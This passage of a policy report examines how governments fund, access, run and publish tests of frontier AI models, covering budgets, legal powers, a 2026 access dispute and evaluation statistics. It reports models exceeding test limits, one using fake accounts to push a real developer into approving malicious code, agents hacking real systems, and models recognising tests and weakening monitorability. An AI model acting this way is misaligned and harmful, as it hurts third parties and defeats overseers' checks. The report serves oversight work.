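Suppose a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including salary, benefits, office space and a security clearance. Then $10 million pays for 33 specialists for a year, with almost nothing left for computing, managers or lawyers.

Computing could easily take 30% of the budget. If a test has 200 tasks, with ten attempts at each and $20 of computing per attempt, one run costs $40,000. To be sure they have got the best out of a model, testers might try five combinations of instructions and tools, which brings the cost to $200,000. Doing this for 15 models a year costs $3 million. The $20 is a guess, and long tasks could cost far more.

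The table gives the number of specialists each budget would support under different assumptions.

| Annual budget | $300,000 each, no computing | $300,000 each, 30% for computing | $500,000 each, 30% for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (CAISSI now) | 33 | 23 | 14 |
| $20 million (the House bill) | 66 | 46 | 28 |
| $89 million (AISI now) | 296 | 207 | 124 |
| $100 million (the withdrawn amendment) | 333 | 233 | 140 |

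Completing one evaluation in 30 days takes about a dozen full-time people, according to the previous section's staffing estimates for federal research centres. With 23 specialists, CAISSI could barely run two evaluations at once. With 14, it could run one, and nobody would be free to design new tests or examine anyone else's. Cheaper staff would help. If 30% of a $10 million budget went to computing, the rest would pay for 35 people at $200,000 each. But the people who accept that salary may not be the ones who can draw out a new model's full capabilities. AI agents that write and run tests would let a small team do more, though some of the savings would be spent on computing.

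The $20 million in the House bill would make CAISSI useful but still small. The Federation of American Scientists' lowest estimate for running an expanded centre is $67 million a year, more than three times as much. AISI's experience suggests that $100 million is not excessive for a country with most of the leading developers.

### Signs that a team is failing

Vacancies at the top are the easiest sign of trouble to spot. A two-month gap between directors is normal in government, but it is more worrying when directors leave soon after they arrive, or when the acting head has another full-time job, as at CAISSI. Someone has to be able to tell a minister or a chief executive that a model is not ready, and a temporary head is badly placed to do it.

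A team may have innocent reasons for not publishing results. It may be testing for weapons risks that it can't discuss, or it may have agreed to let a developer fix a problem first. Outsiders can tell these cases from suppression if the team publishes a list of the models it has tested, with dates, even when the results stay secret. If the list grows and no summaries ever follow, a legislature should ask to see the results in private.

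Some staff will always leave for the companies they test, and a few departures may spread good practice. A government should record how many leavers go to each company and whether they had recently tested its models. It should worry if most of its senior testers go to one developer, or if people start negotiating a job with a company while still testing its model. A waiting period before testers can join such a company would reduce the conflict of interest. But testers already accept less than they could earn elsewhere, so the government would probably have to pay them during the wait.

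Dependence on donated resources builds up more slowly. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million of support from OpenAI and Anthropic. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) explains that the companies are giving computing and model credits, special access to models and technical help, not cash. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, but the lab would still have to pay full price to replace them.

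The lab's main job is to detect biological threats, so the gift isn't a direct conflict of interest. It would become one if the lab started judging whether the donors' models help people make weapons. The donation also gives ministers a reason to stay on good terms with two companies that AISI tests.

AISI relies on developers too, since it can't test an unreleased model unless the company provides it, as the interruption in September 2026 showed. A bigger budget can't remove that dependence, but a government can pay for its own computing. In the example above, free credits would save CAISSI $3 million a year, enough for ten more specialists. But a developer that disliked a result could then halt the next round of tests by letting the credits run out. A team that accepts credits should keep enough money in reserve to finish any test it has started.

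## Getting access to models before and after release

Even a well-funded testing team can only test what a developer lets it see. The team has to agree with the developer on how deeply it can examine a model and whether it can do so before release. Developers weigh the risk of theft or leaks against the possible consequences of refusing.

### Five levels of access

Suppose a government team wants to check the claim that a model cannot give a novice real help with a cyberattack. With query access, the team sends requests to the model and reads the answers, as any customer can. The team can then find out whether the product on sale helps a novice who simply asks, which it couldn't learn from the developer's own report. Once the model is on sale, this testing puts almost no burden on the developer. Before release, the main danger is that details of what the model can do will leak. The testers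 also risk exposing their secret questions, which pass through the developer's servers.

If a model declines to write an attack, testers with only query access often can't tell whether it is unable or unwilling. To find out, they need a version without safeguards, meaning one without the filters that block dangerous requests and, ideally, without the training that makes the model refuse them. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and did things that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to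 approve malicious code.

AISI had deliberately connected the test to the internet, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. A sealed network would have prevented this harm, but anyone who stole a tester's login would still get a capable hacking tool with no safeguards.

To answer some questions, testers need to see a model's internal calculations. Suppose a language model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a working attack on each attempt. A test with 40 attempts would find no working attack 96% of the time, but a criminal who made 5,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Before a language model produces each word, it calculates a probability for every word it might choose. Testers who can see these probabilities can take a known working attack and calculate how likely the model was to write it. The model's chance of success is at least this high, since it might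 reach the same result in other words.

Access to a model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, may help testers deal with evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Either the training improved or the newer models noticed the test. Models would behave well during a test in both cases, so more transcripts may not show which explanation is right. Testers with access to internal states could look for a pattern that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour gets worse. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because suppressing the pattern might disturb something else.

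Developers risk imitation when they share a model's probabilities and internal states. Competitors can use the probabilities to train a cheaper copy, and the internal states reveal something about how the developer built the model. A developer will therefore usually prefer that testers examine both on the developer's computers.

Testers who have the weights, or who can at least fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), can find out what a thief could do with it. They can check whether a little extra training removes the model's refusals or restores a skill the developer tried to remove. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain one after release and the developer can't recall it. Handing over the weights of a closed model is the riskiest access a developer can give a tester, since whoever steals a copy has the whole product permanently. The developer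 can reduce the risk by letting testers fine-tune the model on its servers without giving them the weights.

Auditors need company records and staff interviews to check whether a company released the same version of a model that it submitted, because even complete access to the model won't show this. That is why the AI Assurance Levels depend partly on records and interviews. The records may expose training methods, launch plans and legal weaknesses, and employees may write less down if they know outsiders will read it. Inspectors can read records and interview staff without having access to the model's weights, so a developer might reasonably agree to one kind of access and refuse the other.

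### What each legal basis compels

| | Voluntary agreements with AISI | Executive Order 14409 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Whatever each developer agrees to share | Models whose hacking ability crosses a classified threshold | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| Usual timing | Before release | Up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners | Mostly after release |
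| What a developer must provide | Nothing | Nothing | Documents, information and access to the model |
| If it refuses | AISI can test only the public version | The order sets no penalty, but the government has other powers | A fine, and possibly an order to restrict or withdraw the model |

AISI's agreements have worked mainly because developers get something in return, including free testing by specialists who know about real attackers. The arrangement already had gaps in 2024. According to Computer Weekly, a committee of MPs was worried that year by reports that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, although developers had agreed to such testing at the 2023 summit.

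The United States also uses voluntary agreements. In May 2026 its testing centre added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its partners, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, created the separate route for models that the NSA's director judges to have crossed a classified threshold for hacking ability. The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A rejected draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

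*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) does not oblige developers to hand over unreleased models. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, but the order supports only a weaker claim, that a developer may have no say in how the NSA classifies its model.

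Refusing could still hurt a developer's business. In June the administration placed an export control order on Anthropic, which then withdrew its Mythos and Fable models. The White House later asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Export controls don't entitle government testers to see a model, but they can stop a company from sharing it, so any developer that saw Anthropic withdraw its best products has a good reason to give testers access voluntarily.

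The American scheme is also hard for outsiders to check. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the scheme's classified threshold with the EU's public criteria. The White House finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). There are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner either, and Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have NIST write some.

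TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the review covers only closed models. This seems backwards for security, since a developer can still fix or switch off a closed model after release. Secrecy also doesn't remove the risk of theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

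The EU AI Act is the only one of the three that compels access. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access through the interface that customers' software uses or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Article 92 doesn't mention weights by name, so a developer might contest a request for them.

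A provider that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Their main weakness is that the Commission has no routine right to test a model before release, when finding a problem is most useful, because the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market.

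### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

The interruption to AISI's access began before anyone reported a White House request. In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to expand access.

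On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) discusses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched these models on 22 September, the same day Trump met the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations.

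Explaining the White House's request, a senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American and that the White House had treated every new frontier model this way (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). But AISI had tested earlier American models before release, so if this was the policy, the companies had not always followed it. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request and that the company declined to comment.

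On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again share unreleased models with AISI without getting into trouble, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered Reuters' questions.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. Reports that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 were already circulating on 9 September, 32 days before the reversal, so the gap for that model was longer.

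The security argument has some merit. A model that finds flaws in software could expose American hospitals or power companies, and a short delay gives them time to fix the flaws before more people have the model. But this is a better reason to make AISI wait than to exclude it from testing before release. Britain is a close intelligence ally, and AISI wants access partly to look for the same dangers.

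AISI could still test models after they went on public sale, but it lost the chance to find a problem while the developer could easily delay the launch. The episode also shows that a developer's goodwill isn't enough to guarantee access. Anthropic and OpenAI had cooperated with AISI for years and may well have wanted to continue, but they had more to fear from the White House than from AISI. October's reversal allowed them to share models but did not require it, and another official could withdraw that permission as quickly as the first one did.

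### Should Britain make access compulsory?

The British government has long resisted giving AISI legal powers. Asked about them in July 2025, a minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). Pressure for a change grew after July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. On 4 September, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The minister, Narayan (2026), told another committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Politico reported the White House's request the next day.

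The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the fullest case for legal powers in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI but lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers for model access. The committee argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It wants a government that answers to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable. In early December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, also called for developers to give independent researchers access before commercial release, comparing this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines.

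Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected legislation the day after Metreweli's speech. He argued that frontier AI comes mostly from the United States and China, so British law can do little to constrain it. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he also warned that acting alone could leave Britain without the technology it needs to defend itself against powerful models. The government would rather seek international safeguards when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

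A British law probably wouldn't have prevented the September episode, although the episode is the obvious argument for a legal power. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to choose which government to obey, and the American one had already shown that it could restrict their products. A duty triggered by selling a model in Britain wouldn't have covered Mythos 5.1, since only American organisations could use it. The committee accepts that the developers of most leading models are beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A law would help more in ordinary cases, such as when a developer skips testing to meet a launch date or refuses to provide a version without safeguards.

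Reynolds's reply is a strong argument against a law that would slow development or block releases, but a weaker one against a duty to let AISI run tests. The major developers have already given AISI access to more than 30 models, so the duty would mostly require them to continue. If they left the British market to avoid it, they would lose paying customers to avoid testing they had previously accepted voluntarily. The large American developers also still sell their models in the EU, where the law requires much more of them.

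The European example is only partly reassuring. In 2024 Meta kept some of its models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, although its complaints were largely about data protection. A developer might also stay in Britain but launch there a few weeks late. The delay would matter if criminals elsewhere were already using the model to find security flaws before British companies could use it to look for them.

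Legally requiring access could also make companies less cooperative. A company that now shares a version of its model without safeguards might, on its lawyers' advice, provide only what the law requires. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as already "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

A narrow law could avoid most of these problems. It could require anyone who sells a frontier model in Britain to give AISI access by the day of release, including to a version without safeguards, and fine those who refuse. AISI would have no power to delay the launch, so developers would have little reason to stay away. AISI could keep negotiating for earlier access. Reynolds is right that Britain needs international talks, because only an agreement with Washington could protect that earlier access from another White House request. But the talks are no reason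 to delay the law, and Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before they finish.

### What an access agreement should fix

Whether access is voluntary or compulsory, someone has to write down what the testers will get. A government that is also a customer can put some of these terms in its purchase contract.

The agreement should give testers a minimum number of working days with the model and specify what happens if the developer brings the launch forward. Extra staff can't fully make up for a short window, because some tests take days to run and surprising results have to be checked. If another government asks the developer to withhold a model, the developer should have to tell the testers at once, unless the law forbids it. AISI could then at least have announced the interruption itself, instead of leaving Politico to report it.

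Testers also need to know which model they have. The developer can supply a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. An auditor can later compute the code for the released model and compare the two. The developer should also list the instructions, tools and filters used with the model, since changing these can alter its behaviour even if the weights stay the same. If the developer trains the model further after the test, it should say so and allow a retest.

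Testers should have access to the model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without safeguards shows what the model can do, and testing with them shows how much of that a customer can reach. The access agreement should require a sealed network by default, name who can approve an internet connection, and settle who pays if the model harms a third party.

Confidentiality rules have to protect both developers and testers. Executive Order 14409 calls for rules on cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and disclosure, which mainly protect the developer. Testers need the developer to promise not to read, keep or train on their secret test questions. Officials should also be free to warn the people who can deal with an urgent danger, including allies, without first asking the company's permission.

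The right to publish is probably the hardest term to win. The earlier agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with NIST did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. A developer should have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to point out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but not the power to veto the findings. Even when the findings must stay secret, the testers should be free to publish the model's name, the dates of the test and the level of access they had. They should also be free to say when a developer refused them access.

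## Running a government test and stating what it shows

Once testers have a model, they must turn a general worry into something they can measure. There is no settled procedure for this. NIST was still taking comments in October 2026 on a draft four-stage method for designing evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). AISI's test of hacking ability on a simulated company network called Zero Energy is a good example to follow. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026, along with a long list of the test's flaws.

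### From a harm to a task

"Can AI hack?" is too vague to test, so testers should specify the attacker, the target and any help the attacker has. AISI, for example, asked roughly whether a model could take over a well-defended company network without human help. Testers should also write down in advance which result would justify a warning or a delayed launch, because officials who see the score first can find a reason to set the threshold just above it.

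Testers can't attack a real company, so they need a substitute task. AISI used to adapt public capture-the-flag exercises, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that these were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, which simulated a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete a full attack simulation, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

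Zero Energy is much harder. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for ordinary business, administration and research, and many of the protections a careful company would use. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each model started with a connection to the network but no login, and that AISI gave it only the objective of gaining administrative control of the research area.

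AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers also planted no route for the attacker to find. A test with a planted weakness partly measures whether the model can guess what the designers had in mind. But without one, the designers couldn't be sure anyone could break in. If every model had failed, AISI would not have known whether the models were weak or the network was too strong.

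### Baselines and effort

Testers need a comparison to interpret a score. AISI ran an older model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same network, and it failed every time. This shows that the network was not trivially easy and that the newer models' success reflects a real gain in ability.

To measure uplift, testers need a baseline from people working without the model. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that CAISSI developed with Scale AI, includes one. Its 600 questions have answers that could be used for legitimate research or to do harm. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% alone and about 48% with a model's help (Sehwag 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). The models themselves averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%.

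With help, the graduates gained 16 points but did no better than an average model working alone. They may have asked for the wrong help or ignored good answers. This comparison bears more directly than Zero Energy on the claim that a model cannot give a novice real help. Still, a chemistry graduate isn't a novice, and answering a question is easier than doing the work in a laboratory.

Testers who give a model too little time or poor tools will underestimate it. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that broke into Zero Energy, succeeded in 11 runs, which took a median of 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, it would have recorded at most five successes and might have called the model unreliable.

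The software around a model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a model must work out how to play. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one set-up and 98.6% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The better set-up was also cheaper. It used an adapter from OpenAI that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls, according to R&D World. A government team that didn't know about the adapter could have spent more money and badly underestimated the model. Testers should ask the developer for its best tools, and also try some of their own in case the developer would prefer a low score.

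But better tools can make a test more dangerous. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after Claude Mythos 5 used its internet access against real people. It tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, then resumed most of its testing around the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

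### Repeating and grading the runs

AISI ran the models on Zero Energy repeatedly, with their cyber safeguards switched off.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out is reasonable, and counting it as a failure would only have lowered the success rate to 92%. In a closer contest, though, a tester could change the result by deciding afterwards which failures were the equipment's fault. The team should set the rule for excluding such failures before the first run.

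Grading was easy because a run counted as a success only if the model obtained a secret that gave it control of the research area. Written answers are harder to grade because two specialists may disagree about whether a set of instructions would work. The specialists should therefore grade separately and without knowing which model wrote the answer.

Someone should also read the logs of successful runs. AISI found that a fault in the range's router let the model reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. An automatic grader would have counted these runs as successes even though the model had skipped part of the exercise.

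### What the numbers can support

Suppose a model succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts, or 30%. The standard error, which is roughly how much the result would vary if the team repeated the whole test, is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40), or about 7 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 44%. If another model succeeds in 18 of 40, the gap is 15 points with a standard error of about 11, so the team can't yet say which model is better. It would need four times as many attempts to halve the standard error.

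This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the 40 attempts were four tries at each of ten tasks, and that the model solved three of the tasks every time and never solved the other seven. The repeated tries would add no information about how it would do on new tasks, and the standard error would double to about 14 points.

This problem is extreme in Zero Energy, because every run attacked the same network. Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed against that network at least 78% of the time, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would do against a different company.

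Error margins matter for bad behaviour too. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of AISI's earlier test in 9 of 43 runs, a rate of 21% with a standard error of about 6 points. The true rate might be as low as 9% or as high as 33%, but it was too high to dismiss as a fluke.

Testers often see no failures, but that doesn't prove a model is safe. A model that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 independent runs without a failure, so a clean test of that size can't rule out a failure rate of about 3%. If people use the model a million times a day in similar ways, there could be up to 30,000 failures daily.

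| Independent runs with no failures | Failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 220,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

Developers' reports need the same care. OpenAI tested whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The improvement is large, but how much a 0% result shows depends on the number of runs. After 20 clean runs, a true rate of 14% would still be plausible. OpenAI later added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

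Some serious failures are too rare for an ordinary test to find. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of Claude getting into real outside systems without permission. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a test of 100 runs would have had roughly a 0.2% chance of catching one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts and that Anthropic later found a fourth case. Governments need incident reports and monitoring of models in use to find problems this rare.

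### Leaked questions and unrealistic tasks

A model may score well because the questions were in its training data. Testers can check for this by writing new questions of the same difficulty. If a model gets 80% on the old questions and 55% on the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked.

It is better to prevent leaks. NIST (2026) has started a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data in a sealed-off environment. Testers can also use material too recent for the model to have learned. OpenAI did this with an internal test built from security flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%. Newer models can learn this material, so testers have to keep replacing it.

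Realism is harder to achieve. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team to watch for intruders or respond to an attack. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. Most of these differences probably made the attack easier.

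On the other hand, AISI acknowledged that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve the results. Nobody knows the net effect of these differences, so a success rate on Zero Energy isn't an estimate of the success rate against real companies.

Testers can sometimes use real systems safely. In a two-week exercise, the AI Security Institute had models look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform, then fixed several real problems that turned up. Defensive tasks like this are easier to run on something close to a working system. To test attacks, a team could at least build several different networks and add human defenders to some of them.

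### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracks this kind of problem in AISI's testing of unreleased models. It examines the properties that let a monitor, often a second AI that reads a model's actions and written reasoning, catch the model doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

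One of the models was a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases this model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

The model might consider the possibility and then act as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that it changed its behaviour that often. But the high figure makes the effect hard to measure, because the idea would fail to come up in only about four of every 100 runs, leaving testers few cases for comparison.

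Anthropic's own figure instead measures whether awareness of the test shaped a substantive choice, as scored by a judge after its investigators used tools to read the model's internal states. The score was high in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because a model that behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test would be much less worrying, however often it suspects one.

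In principle, testers can measure the effect by writing two versions of each task, one that is obviously a test and one that looks like ordinary work. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 100 obvious tests and 10 of 100 realistic ones. The difference is 8 percentage points with a standard error of about 3, which is decent evidence that the model behaves better when the test is obvious. But if the model also recognizes the realistic version as a test, the two rates could match, and testers could wrongly conclude that there is no effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

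Evaluation awareness casts more doubt on a model's failures than on its successes, because a model can hide an ability but can't fake breaking into a network. The successes on Zero Energy are still evidence of ability even if the models knew they were being tested. Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, since it may attack a network freely if it believes the network is simulated. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

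### Who owns the yardstick?

Governments often need private help to build a test, and DualChem shows what each side can contribute. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and CAISSI and other government experts helped decide the scope and types of question. Scale brought experience in building evaluations. The two sides signed a research agreement in February 2025 and published their first benchmark 20 months later.

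In *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026), Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also says Scale could "easily" build more tests in any field the government cares about. That might save CAISSI a lot of work, but the choice of questions and scoring rules shapes the results, so a government that can't inspect or change those questions and rules has handed over part of the decision.

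Scale also has commercial interests in AI. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49% stake in the company in June 2025. SpecterOps also sells cyber ranges for testing AI, and on 5 November 2026 it joined OpenAI's partner network, according to SpecterOps (2026). Less than four weeks later, AISI published results for OpenAI's models on a range that SpecterOps had helped to build. There is no evidence that either company leaked anything or favoured anyone. But a company that helps build a secret test has a conflict of interest if it also works with another company that would benefit from seeing the test, and the government should manage that conflict.

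A government should have the right to keep a full copy of any test it helps a partner create, run it without the partner and change the scoring. The contract should name everyone who can see the secret questions and prohibit the partner from selling those questions to developers. It should also require the partner to disclose new deals with companies whose models the government tests. A government team could write a few dozen extra questions that the partner never sees. If a model does much better on the partner's questions than on these, the team should investigate.

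### Stating the conclusion

A fair one-paragraph conclusion for Zero Energy might read:

"With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research area of one simulated company network in all 12 attempts, without human help. The median attempt cost $168. No security team was watching, and a fault in the network gave the model an easier start. We did not test whether a customer could get the public version to do this, or how often the model would succeed against other networks."

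The median result belongs in the first lines because readers will otherwise remember the most dramatic run. Two headlines gave the fastest time: *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). That run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026). The median run took almost three times as long.

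Testers should also state in their conclusion whether the test was hard enough. Shanklin reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". Now that two models have succeeded in every completed run, the range can show whether a later model is faster or cheaper, but not whether it succeeds more often. METR (2026) had a similar problem when it tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it stated that the tasks could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It disclosed that this judgment was based partly on trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic, so readers could see how much of the conclusion came from the test itself.

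Officials also need to know how the finding bears on their original question. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy does not directly test the claim about the novice. But a model that needs only an objective leaves little for a skilled person to do. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the claim now depends mostly on whether its safeguards work and whether a novice could set up the attack.

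### Publishing results or keeping them secret

The best reason to publish a test result is that people outside government can act on it. After AISI's announcement, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience. They may have only a few months to do so. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's system card in September 2026, so if open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, anyone might be able to download a comparable model between January and April 2027. The safeguards on OpenAI's product would offer no protection against someone using that model.

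Publishing reports also lets outsiders find mistakes and discourages testers from softening a result to please a company or a minister. When CAISSI stopped publishing its reports in 2026, outsiders could no longer check them.

The main risks of publishing a test report are that it helps attackers or spoils the test for later models. These are good reasons to hide transcripts, working methods and secret questions, but they rarely justify hiding the fact that a model did well. Criminals can try a public model themselves, while a hospital or a small company probably won't run its own tests.

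Open-weight models are a harder case because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. In 2026, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. A warning between those dates gives defenders some time to prepare, but it also gives attackers a reason to wait for the weights.

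For hacking tests, a government should normally publish the model, the dates, the number of runs, the success rate, the typical cost and the main flaws. It can wait a few weeks if the developer or a software company needs time to fix a specific problem. Tests for biological and chemical weapons need more secrecy, because even the scores for each step could show an attacker where the model is most useful. The public version might give only an overall judgement and the testers' confidence in it, while legislators with security clearance see the rest.

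## Negotiating and buying from AI suppliers

An agency that buys AI can ask its supplier for things that a testing institute without legal powers cannot insist on, because the agency can buy from another supplier instead. This works only if the agency asks before it signs the contract and can check afterwards whether the supplier is doing what it agreed to do.

### The contract, term by term

Suppose a benefits agency wants a model to read disability claims and summarise each one for a caseworker.

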